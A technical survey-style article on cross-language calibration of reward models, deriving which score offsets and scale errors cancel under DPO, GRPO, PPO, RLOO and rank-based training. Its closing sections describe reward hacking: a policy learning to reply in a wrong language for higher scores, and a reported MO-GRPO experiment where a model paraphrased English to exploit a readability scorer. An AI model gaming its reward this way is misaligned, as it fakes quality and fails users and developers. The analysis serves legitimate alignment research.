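# Cross-lingual calibration of reward models in preference optimisation

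## Reward models, preference pairs and scores in several languages

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, with a higher number meant to indicate a better answer. Developers use it in place of human judges, who could never rate the millions of answers that a language model produces during training. Reward models learn mostly from judgments of English text, yet developers apply them to answers in dozens of languages. Cross-language calibration means that equally good answers get equal scores whatever their language. Reward models often lack it. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that the same content gets different scores in different languages. How much harm this does depends on how the scores are used. By one argument, it may do no harm in preference optimisation, a family of methods that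 train a language model on comparisons between answers.

### Learning scores from pairs

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, by a person or by another language model. To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which the probability that answer A beats answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

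$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take an existing language model, add a linear layer that outputs one number, and adjust the whole network to minimise the average of

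$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. A pair that the model puts in the right order by 2 points costs about 0.13; the same pair in the wrong order costs about 2.13.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding one constant to every score changes no probability, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the loss never compares answers to different prompts. A Danish translation of an English prompt is a different prompt. So if the two answers in each training pair share a language, the loss does not fix the level of Danish scores relative to English ones, and a reward model can fit its training data perfectly while scoring every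 Danish answer two points too high. Some developers shift the scores so that their average over the training data is zero, but a single shift changes the scores in every language by the same amount and leaves the gap between languages unchanged.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers label preference pairs in much the same way, marking a high-scoring answer as chosen and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt as rejected.

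Filtering compares scores across prompts, whether a developer is selecting the best 30% of a large pool of answers or a safety filter is applying a fixed cut-off. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and a pool of 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, and subtracted from each score the reward model's average score on other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the order of answers within every prompt unchanged. Yet when they kept the top 30% of the pool, between 23% and 50% of the selected answers changed, and the average human helpfulness rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The subtracted averages evidently carried useful information, since removing them made the selection worse. The experiment is evidence that score levels matter for filtering, but it doesn't show how harmful a language offset is, because the averages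 belonged to prompts and not to languages.

Reinforcement learning is harder to place. Here the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the model it started from, and KL a measure of how far the two have drifted apart, with β setting the price of drift. The algorithm takes in the score itself, so what a wrong level does depends on the details of the algorithm.

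### English preferences on a multilingual base

Cost explains much of the reliance on English. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) observes that developers can often build ordinary training examples for a new language automatically, whereas preference data in principle needs human judgments. It also argues that a reward model trained to tell good English answers from bad ones may be able to do the same in Spanish if its underlying language model was pretrained on text in many languages. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) calls English preference data a lingua franca because reward models trained on it had higher average accuracy on a multilingual test than models trained on preferences in the target language.

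Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) write in *M-REWARDBENCH* that developers train and evaluate reward models primarily in English. *mR3* (2025), however, draws on several collections of multilingual preference data. It describes a set of about 140,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users in 126 languages, with 52% of the votes in English, and HelpSteer3-Preference, which has about 40,000 human-annotated pairs in 13 languages.

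A reward model described as "English-trained" can also have been trained on many pairs in other languages. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) presents an open series of eight reward models, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone on 26 million pairs selected from a collection of 40 million. Over 95% of the pairs are in English and roughly 2.5% in Chinese, with German, French and Spanish among the rest. If the larger collection has the same make-up, about a million of its pairs are in Chinese, some 25 times the total number in HelpSteer3-Preference.

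### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) to get rid of the reinforcement learning step. They began from the objective above, whose best solution one can write down exactly, and turned the formula round so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

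Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, far too expensive to compute. But it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it drops out as soon as one puts the formula into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

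Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability before training. DPO trains the model to give the chosen answer a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the implicit rewards still put in the wrong order. When training starts, the model is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs have equal weight.

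No external reward model appears in this loss. When a developer uses one to label the pairs, its scores determine only which answers go into the data and which of the two counts as chosen. A pair whose scores differ by a tenth of a point enters the loss in the same way as a pair whose scores differ by ten. This is easy to miss because the literature uses "reward gap" both for the difference between two external scores and for the difference between two implicit rewards.

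### Two things called calibration

In much of the literature, a calibrated reward model is one whose preference probabilities match observed frequencies. When such a model gives answer A a 70% chance of winning, annotators prefer A in about 70% of those pairs. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *RewardUQ* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) both use. It is calculated by sorting predictions into bins by probability, finding the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed share in each bin, and averaging these differences.

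*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out that if one always records the probability of the answer that annotators chose, the observed share of pairs in which that answer wins is 100% by construction, so only a model that is certain and right every time can reach zero calibration error. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each pair a second time with the answers swapped and the label reversed. *WildReward* (2026) gives an example of a good result. It fits a logistic curve with two free parameters on half of a benchmark's data and reports an average error below 3% on the other half.

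Cross-language calibration is separate from the calibration of preference probabilities, and a reward model can have either without the other. Adding two points to every Danish score leaves the probabilities for pairs of Danish answers unchanged, so the expected calibration error on those pairs stays the same, but Danish and English scores are no longer comparable. Multiplying every score in every language by three still gives equally good answers equal scores, but it makes the model far too confident. From here on, "calibration" means cross-language calibration unless the text refers to probabilities.

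### A simple model of the scores

It helps to split a score into parts. For an answer y in language ℓ, write

$$R(x,y) = a_\ell \, q(x,y) + b_\ell + e(x,y)$$

where q is the true quality of the answer, a_ℓ a positive scale, b_ℓ an offset, and e an error specific to the answer. The offset takes up whatever is common to all answers in the language, so e averages to zero within each language. Perfect cross-language calibration would mean that a and b are the same for every language and e is zero throughout.

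Suppose a good answer has quality 3 and a weak one quality 1, and the reward model scores the English versions correctly. The Danish versions could then go wrong in several ways:

| Case | Score of good answer | Score of weak answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no error | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Danish, offset of +2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Danish, scale of 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Danish, errors of −1.5 and +1 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

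With the offset, a weak Danish answer gets the same score as a good English one, but the gap between the Danish answers is unchanged. Halving the scale shrinks that gap without reversing it, though a smaller answer-specific error is then enough to reverse it. The weak Danish answer outscores the good one only in the last row. Errors of this sort often depend on the combination of language and answer, as when a reward model detects a factual error in English but misses the same error in Danish. Adding or subtracting a constant for each language cannot remove this language-by-item interaction.

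The model is an idealisation, and its weak point is q, because nobody observes quality directly. Researchers mostly work around this by translating the same answers into many languages and assuming that their quality stays the same. But a clumsy translation is a worse answer, so part of what looks like a scoring error may correctly reflect a poor translation.

The standard test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy: the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. RewardBench, the English benchmark that made the measure standard, has 2,985 such pairs, and Gureja and colleagues translated most of them into 23 other languages to make M-RewardBench. In the terms of the score model, a pair counts as correct when

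$$a_\ell\,(q_c - q_r) + e_c - e_r > 0$$

This expression does not include the offset. Zhou and colleagues consider that a defect of the measure, because even when an evaluator has high pairwise accuracy in every language, a single cut-off on its scores can set very different standards for different languages. But the omission is convenient for anyone who only wants to label pairs within a language.

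### The claim

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, tuned two multilingual language models with DPO on the models' own answers, using a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to pick the pairs. They hypothesised that "consistent within-language ranking suffices despite cross-lingual miscalibration", because the DPO objective depends on a relative reward gap and not on absolute scores. They therefore predicted that a reward model trained on English preferences, on top of a multilingual base, should be enough for tuning in other languages as long as it compares answers in the same language. They also predicted that on-policy data, meaning answers generated by the model being trained, should matter more than how good the generator is.

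Zhang and colleagues call their reward model English-only, but the language shares reported by Liu and colleagues contradict this. In their main text, Zhang and colleagues require consistent scoring "within and across" languages, while in an appendix they require only consistent ranking within each language. The second version makes the hypothesis interesting but also limits where it applies, because a mixed-language pair, with a chosen answer in one language and a rejected answer in another, involves directly comparing scores from two languages.

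"Suffices" is also ambiguous. It could mean that tuning improves the model, or that a perfectly calibrated reward model would have done no better. A mediocre ranking might be enough to improve the model.

For same-language pairs, part of the claim follows from algebra, because adding the same offset to both scores cannot change which answer scores higher. The rest is an empirical assumption that reward models' errors outside English are mostly offsets and mild changes of scale, with little answer-specific error. High pairwise accuracy in languages far from English would support this assumption, as would tuning gains in languages whose score levels are plainly off. If accuracy instead drops sharply away from English, the claim could still hold wherever the reward model ranks answers well, but it would be of no use in the languages where people most want it. The claim would be damaged more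 if the reward model ranked answers well in some language and tuning still failed, or if a reward model trained on local preferences picked better pairs from the same pool of answers. Successful tuning in languages whose score levels barely differ would be weak evidence for the claim, since there would be hardly any miscalibration to test the method against.

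## Theory: which score errors cancel in each training method

Suppose that every answer is in the same language as its prompt, so that all the answers competing for a prompt share one offset and one scale. Suppose also that the reward model makes no answer-specific errors, so that its scores in each language are the correct scores multiplied by the scale and shifted by the offset. One can then derive exactly which errors reach the tuned model, and they depend a good deal on the training method.

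In a small example for checking the derivations, a reward model gives three English answers the scores 6, 2 and −1. It scores equally good Hindi answers at 0.8 times these values plus 5, which gives 9.8, 6.6 and 4.2. Hindi therefore has a scale of 0.8 and an offset of 5 relative to English. A reward model may also stretch one part of the range more than another without changing the order of the scores, for instance by raising the middle English score from 2 to 5. Any change that preserves the order is called a monotone distortion, and offsets and changes of scale are the simplest cases.

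### Two reward gaps

Zhang and colleagues appeal to a relative gap, which in their equations is a gap between implicit rewards. External scores affect DPO only by determining which pairs are chosen and how they are labelled. Labelled DPO can therefore be immune even to monotone distortion of those scores, which is a stronger conclusion than theirs.

To prove this, suppose that a developer always pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and let m be any strictly increasing function. Since R(x, y₁) > R(x, y₂) exactly when m(R(x, y₁)) > m(R(x, y₂)), replacing R by m(R) changes no pair and no label. The training data are therefore the same, and so is the tuned model, apart from randomness in training. In the example, the answers scoring 6 and −1 form the English pair and those scoring 9.8 and 4.2 form the Hindi pair, with the best answer chosen each time. The proof requires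 a selection rule that uses only the order of the scores. Zhang and colleagues pick the rejected answer by its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so offset and scale don't affect their choice, but some other monotone distortions can.

Implicit gaps can differ between languages for reasons unrelated to an external reward model. In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers into five languages and measured how much higher each language model's average log-probability per token was for the safe answer than for the unsafe one. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. These figures come entirely from the language model's own probabilities, so they are not evidence that reward models compress their scores in Swahili. Their proposed training method pulls the gap in each target language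 towards the English one, so it does use the size of a gap, but not a gap between external scores.

A preference label omits the distance between the external scores, so it doesn't specify how far training should push each pair. For a fixed label, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit gap grows, so in practice the learning rate and the number of steps determine the final gap. IPO (identity preference optimisation), a related method, instead pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). This target is the same for every pair in every language, so IPO is as insensitive to the external scores as DPO.

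The analysis so far assumes deterministic labels. A developer could instead draw each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability. The top answer would then beat the middle one in 98.2% of English draws and 96.1% of Hindi draws. With enough draws and a flexible enough model, the implicit gap would converge to the external gap, which is 4 in English and 3.2 in Hindi. The scale error would therefore remain, although the offset would still cancel.

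### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

This relation sorts all reward functions into classes. A language offset is one example of f(x), equal to the offset of the language in which x is written. Reward functions in the same class give the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, because f(x) cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several answers. In that model, f(x) cancels because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number.

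All members of a class also lead to the same optimal policy, "policy" being the usual word for the language model in training. For a given reward function, the best solution of the KL-regularised objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

Adding f(x) to the reward gives

$$\pi_{r'}(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{e^{f(x)/\beta}\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}} = \pi_r(y \mid x)$$

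Scoring every Hindi answer five points too high therefore does not change the exact optimum of reinforcement learning. The proof treats each prompt separately, so it would also cover offsets that vary between Hindi prompts.

Each class contains exactly one function that has the form of an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that it is the one for which the sum in the denominator equals 1. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the level of its implicit rewards, so they cannot retain an external offset.

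The result extends to rewards for single tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) widens the classes to include potential-based shaping, which adds to each token's reward the change in some quantity Φ from before the token to after it. Over a complete answer, these changes add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero at the end of every answer, the total depends only on the prompt. The theorem therefore requires that the two answers start from the same prompt and run to completion.

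*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework for results like these. Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited, so the framework compares data sources and downstream tasks by which changes in reward do not affect them. Preference pairs do not determine the language offset, but this is harmless for KL-regularised optimisation because the offset does not affect it either. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the fact that such offsets cancel in preference pairs to prove that a set of candidate reward functions can reproduce the true preference probabilities exactly without containing the true reward function, provided that some member differs from it only by a prompt-dependent shift.

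Other kinds of training data do fix the level of the scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that regression on numerical ratings penalises a reward model when its average score for a prompt differs from the average rating. Such training would discourage language offsets, but only in languages where the training data includes ratings on a common scale.

### Scale and the effective β

Scale behaves differently. Putting aR + b into the formula for the optimal policy removes b and leaves

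$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{aR(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum for the original scores with β/a in place of β. In Hindi, where a is 0.8, a nominal β of 1 works like a β of 1.25, so the tuned Hindi model stays closer to its starting point than the English one, although the developer used the same β for both.

If the model originally gave the top two answers equal probability, the optimal odds between them at β = 1 are e⁴, or about 54.6 to 1, in English and e^3.2, or about 24.5 to 1, in Hindi. If the three answers were the only possible ones and equally likely at the start, the best would get 98.1% of the probability in English and 95.7% in Hindi. The difference is small because the score gaps in both languages are large compared with β, so the best answer gets almost all the probability in either case.

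The effect is proportionally larger under a stronger penalty. With β = 10, the share of the best answer rises from 33.3% to 46.1% in English but only to 43.5% in Hindi. For such mild tuning, a second-order approximation gives the general pattern:

$$\text{gain in average quality} \approx \frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}(q), \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{a^2}{2\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The variance here is the variance in true quality among the untuned model's answers. Hindi gets about 80% of the English improvement and 64% of the English drift. A compressed scale weakens tuning in that language but doesn't change its direction. A developer who knew the scale factor a could correct for this by setting β to 0.8 for Hindi, but estimating a requires answers of known relative quality in both languages.

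The training data for a reward model contain some information about scale. If annotators prefer the better answer 88% of the time, halving a score gap of 2 lowers the predicted probability of that preference from 88% to 73% and raises the Bradley-Terry loss. A language with plenty of its own preference pairs should therefore have a roughly correct scale. If a language has few or no pairs, its scale depends on how the English training generalises.

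Some preference-tuning methods use the external gap as a target. Reward-aware preference optimisation fits the implicit reward gap to a multiple of the external one, and REBEL does much the same in rounds, taking the latest version of the model as the reference each time. With squared error, the loss for one pair is

$$\Big(\Delta r_\theta - \eta\,\big[R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

where Δr_θ is the gap between implicit rewards and η a constant that the developer chooses. The offset cancels inside the square brackets. The target for the top two answers, however, is 4η in English and 3.2η in Hindi, so a compressed scale again produces weaker tuning. In REBEL the scale acts as a step size, and repeated rounds can partly make up for small steps.

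Methods that fit the reward model's score gaps use information that labelled DPO discards. If the gaps are meaningful, these methods can train the policy to prefer a response strongly when it is clearly better and weakly when it is only slightly better. But if the gaps are too small or too large in some language, the methods fit that error too.

### Learning from sampled answers

Reinforcement learning algorithms approach the optimum through many updates, each based on a limited number of sampled answers. An offset can affect that process even though it leaves the optimum where it was. In the simplest algorithm, each sampled answer contributes its score multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more likely. Over all possible answers, an offset b contributes on average

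$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The contribution averages to zero across samples, but it is not zero for each sample. All three Hindi scores are positive, so an algorithm that used them directly would make any sampled answer more likely, including the worst. In English, the worst answer has a negative score and would become less likely. Over enough samples the unwanted changes cancel, but they make training noisier. Rafailov and colleagues identify this as a source of instability in reinforcement learning. A normalising term can greatly reduce the variance of the updates without affecting the optimum.

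The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the default algorithm for this purpose, trains a second network to predict the expected score and bases its updates on the advantage, which is the actual score minus the predicted one. If the untuned model writes the three answers equally often, the correct baseline is about 2.3 in English and 6.9 in Hindi. Once the network predicts these values, the offset cancels out of the updates.

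Until the second network has learned a language's offset, the offset does not fully cancel. PPO also limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and the sign of the advantage determines whether the limit applies to increases or decreases. If the baseline is too low for Hindi, a bad answer can get a positive advantage. The update then raises the answer's probability instead of lowering it, and the limit applies to increases instead of decreases. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) accordingly argues that PPO can produce different results from two reward models with identical preference information. This is consistent with the proof above, which concerns the exact optimum and not the training that leads to it. A language offset should be among the easier errors for the second network to learn, since the prompt reveals the language, but this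 is a plausibility argument and not a measurement.

Wu and colleagues remove the problem by rewriting the gradient in terms of differences. If one uses the expected score as the baseline and averages over which of two sampled answers comes first, the basic gradient becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2))\,\nabla \log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}\big]$$

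The P3O algorithm builds on this formula and needs no second network. The P3O paper reports a better trade-off between reward and drift than PPO or DPO gives. But P3O also works on whole answers, while PPO updates token by token, so we cannot credit the improvement to the cancellation alone.

A more common solution is to sample several answers to one prompt and compute the baseline from their scores. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the mean of the other scores from each score. The advantages are then 5.5, −0.5 and −5 in English and 4.4, −0.4 and −4 in Hindi. The subtraction removes the offset but not the factor of 0.8.

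GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation s:

$$\frac{(aR_i + b) - (a\bar R + b)}{a s} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s}$$

Both errors cancel, so the advantages are 1.28, −0.12 and −1.16 in either language. *VeriGate* (2026) proves the same property for a variant of GRPO in which a reward model scores each step of a solution, even when the scale and offset differ from prompt to prompt. The balance between reward and drift is also unaffected, because GRPO normally keeps the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss. If a developer subtracted the penalty from the score before standardising, the errors would no longer cancel exactly.

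When all answers to a prompt are about equally good, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies tiny score differences that may be mostly noise. Some versions of GRPO therefore omit the division. The offset then still cancels but the difference in scale does not, so the best answer's advantage is 3.67 in English and 2.93 in Hindi.

Neither version is immune to monotone distortion. If the reward model raises the middle English score from 2 to 5, the group mean rises from 2.33 to 3.33, and the middle answer moves from slightly below the mean to clearly above it. Training now makes that answer more likely where before it made it less likely, although the reward model still ranks the three correctly. At the level of pairs the change is milder. With gᵢ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer i, and m answers in the group,

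$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)\,g_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting the final rewards of coding agents early, concludes from a formula of this type that a distorted gap can change the weight of a pair's contribution but cannot reverse it, as long as the order is right. The middle answer still changes direction because its advantage combines a win over the worst answer with a loss to the best, and the distortion has made the win larger and the loss smaller.

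### Ranks within each prompt

A developer can make reinforcement learning depend on order alone by replacing each score with a rank. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, define the rank of an answer as the probability that it outscores a fresh answer to the same prompt from the untuned model, counting ties as half:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(R(x,y) > R(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(R(x,y) = R(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

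If the three example answers are equally likely, their ranks are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 in both languages. The paper proves that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores changes C, which covers offset, scale and monotone distortion. It also proves that, if ties never occur, the ranks of the untuned model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, whatever the reward model.

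Tuning therefore has the same strength in every language. With ranks as the reward and a β of 0.1, Balashankar and colleagues' formulas imply that in both Hindi and English the optimal model beats the untuned one 90% of the time, with a KL drift of about 1.3. A win here means a higher score from the reward model. Where a language model's Hindi answers hardly differ in quality, the same win rate corresponds to a smaller real improvement, which the ranks don't show.

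In practice the developer estimates the ranks by sampling. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt, and their error bound implies a 95% probability that all estimated ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. They then trained with PPO and used a larger reward model as the judge. The ranked version achieved a better trade-off between win rate and drift than the alternatives on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same on summarisation. It performed similarly to GRPO. The data were English, so the experiments support discarding score levels and distances within one language but don't test doing so across several.

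In the same work, Balashankar and colleagues trained a reward model on English helpfulness preferences, scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and compared scores with ranks. The two differed markedly on most prompts, and the size of the difference depended on the prompt. The researchers call this miscalibration, but their sense differs from both meanings introduced earlier, because true quality need not be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten prompts is a small sample, but the result suggests that the relation between score and rank varies from prompt to prompt even within English, so the simple score model with one offset and one scale per language is probably too simple. The proofs for labelled DPO, GRPO and ranks still hold because they work one prompt at a time.

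### Cut-offs and filters

Best-of-n selection within a prompt returns the top answer in both languages. A global threshold does not treat them alike. With a scale of a and an offset of b, a cut-off of τ accepts an answer when its quality exceeds

$$\frac{\tau - b}{a}$$

With a cut-off of 5, an answer needs a quality of 5 in English and 0 in Hindi. The filter accepts one of the English answers and two of the Hindi ones, including one whose English equivalent it rejects.

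Even within English, the same score threshold can keep a different share of answers from one data set to the next. For five of the six reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of those in its successor, HelpSteer2. Some of that shift may be justified, because the two data sets took their answers from different sources.

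Filtering pairs by score can bring the errors back into labelled DPO. Developers may drop prompts on which even the chosen answer scores poorly, in which case the offset affects how many Hindi pairs remain. They may also keep only pairs with a wide score gap. A minimum gap of 3.5 would keep the pair made from the top two English answers, whose gap is 4, and drop the Hindi pair, whose gap is 3.2. The labels on the remaining pairs stay correct, but the mix of languages and prompts changes.

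It is unclear how much such changes affect the tuned model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran DPO on two selections from the same English pool, one made by raw score and the other by score minus the prompt's average. The selections overlapped little, yet judges preferred neither model. The test was weak, though, because both models won only 50% to 51% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the judges often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

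Similar errors affect evaluation with a reward model. The offset in Hindi scores cancels when comparing two language models' average scores on the same Hindi prompts, but not when comparing one model's Hindi average with its English average. If Hindi scores are compressed, a one-point rise in Hindi also represents a larger improvement than a one-point rise in English.

### The methods compared

The table assumes same-language answers, a correct ranking, and labels or selections that use order alone.

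| Method | Offset | Scale | Monotone distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled DPO, IPO | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| REBEL, reward-aware preference optimisation | No effect | Changes the target gap | Changes target gaps unevenly |
| RLOO, GRPO without division | No effect | Multiplies the advantages | Changes advantages, sometimes their sign |
| GRPO with division | No effect | No effect | Changes advantages, sometimes their sign |
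| PPO with a value baseline | None at the optimum, but can disturb training | Changes the effective β | Changes the optimum |
| Reinforcement learning on per-prompt ranks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Global threshold | Moves the quality bar | Moves the quality bar | Moves the quality bar |

The entries for GRPO and PPO refer to the plain algorithms. Many implementations also standardise over a batch of different prompts, which can be in different languages.

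The last column qualifies a principle from the theory of reward modelling. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argue that a reward model needs only to rank answers as the true reward does, a property they call order consistency. They therefore treat the Bradley-Terry model as one option among several and propose ordinary yes-or-no classifiers as an alternative, comparing the two in more than 12,000 experimental set-ups. Order consistency within each prompt is enough for labelled DPO and best-of-n, but it does not determine the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning on raw scores. For example, raising the middle English score from 2 to 5 leaves the ranking unchanged, but at β = 1 it cuts the optimal odds of the top answer over the second from 54.6 to 2.7.

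## Theory: when the cancellation fails

The cancellation proofs assume that all answers to a prompt are in one language, that training never compares scores from different prompts, and that the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Developers can easily break these assumptions without noticing, and the damage ranges from extra noise to a model that learns to reply in the wrong language.

### Mixed-language pairs

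An offset cancels because both answers share it. If two answers to a prompt are in different languages, each has its own offset and scale, and the gap between their scores is

$$R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2) = a_1 q_1 - a_2 q_2 + (b_1 - b_2) + e_1 - e_2$$

In the running example, the best English answer scores 6 and the middling Hindi answer scores 6.6, so a developer who labels pairs by score would mark the worse answer as chosen. The three English and three Hindi answers form nine pairs with one answer in each language. In six of these, one answer is better than the other, and the reward model scores a worse Hindi answer higher in two of the six. It also scores the Hindi answer higher in all three pairs of equally good answers.

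A mixed pair also teaches the model which language to use. The log-probability of an answer splits into two parts:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi(\ell \mid x) + \log \pi(y \mid x, \ell)$$

Here π(ℓ | x) is the probability that the model replies to x in language ℓ. When both answers in a pair are in the same language, this term is the same for both and drops out of the DPO loss. When the languages differ, the term stays, so the model can lower its loss by replying more often in the language of the chosen answers, without writing better answers in any language.

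Building each pair from answers in the same language removes the offset with no need to estimate it. But such pairs contain no information about which language to reply in, so the model has to learn that elsewhere.

A developer who mixes languages within pairs can at least check that each language appears about equally often among the chosen and the rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues report roughly this balance in their multilingual data, where some pairs appear to mix languages. One would expect this balance if offsets between their seven languages were too small to decide many pairs, but also if the two answers in nearly every pair were in the same language.

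### The incentive to switch language

In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own answers, and nothing in the objective forces it to write them in the language of the prompt. If Hindi answers score higher, answering in Hindi raises the reward. The formula for the optimal policy shows by how much. Tuning multiplies the odds of a Hindi reply over an English one by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\,\text{Hindi})}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\,\text{English})}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\big]}$$

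For a pure offset b, this factor is e^{b/β}. Suppose the untuned model replies to an English prompt in Hindi 1% of the time, and the three example answers are equally likely within each language. With correct scores, the Hindi share would stay at 1% for any β, but with the distorted scores the optimal share is 1.5% at β = 10, 32% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.5.

Standardising scores within each prompt doesn't help here, because it subtracts the same mean from answers with different offsets. In a GRPO group with the three English answers and the middling Hindi one, the Hindi answer gets an advantage of 1.03, the highest in the group, while the equally good English answer gets −0.45. Replacing scores with ranks would not help either, because the scores put the answers in the wrong order.

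The incentive depends on the policy sampling the other language. If each answer has a 1% chance of being in Hindi and there are eight answers per prompt, only about 8% of groups contain a Hindi answer. But each Hindi answer that scores well makes later ones more likely.

The calculation also assumes that a Hindi answer to an English prompt receives the usual Hindi offset. This is uncertain, because a reward model may score an answer lower for being in the wrong language. Zhou and colleagues translated the prompts together with the answers, so their measurements don't cover this case. They mention that the score differences could lead to switching languages for a higher reward, but they did not test for it.

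### Observed cases of switching

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, come closest to observing this failure. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese. The reward was the sum of two automatic scores, one for accuracy and one, from the multilingual scorer TRank, for readability. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after, and the trained model won only 33% of comparisons with its untuned version when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. In a similar experiment with Japanese, the model learned to paraphrase the English sentence in simpler English. One such paraphrase got a readability score of 0.99, while a real Japanese translation from a model trained with the researchers' own method got 0.40.

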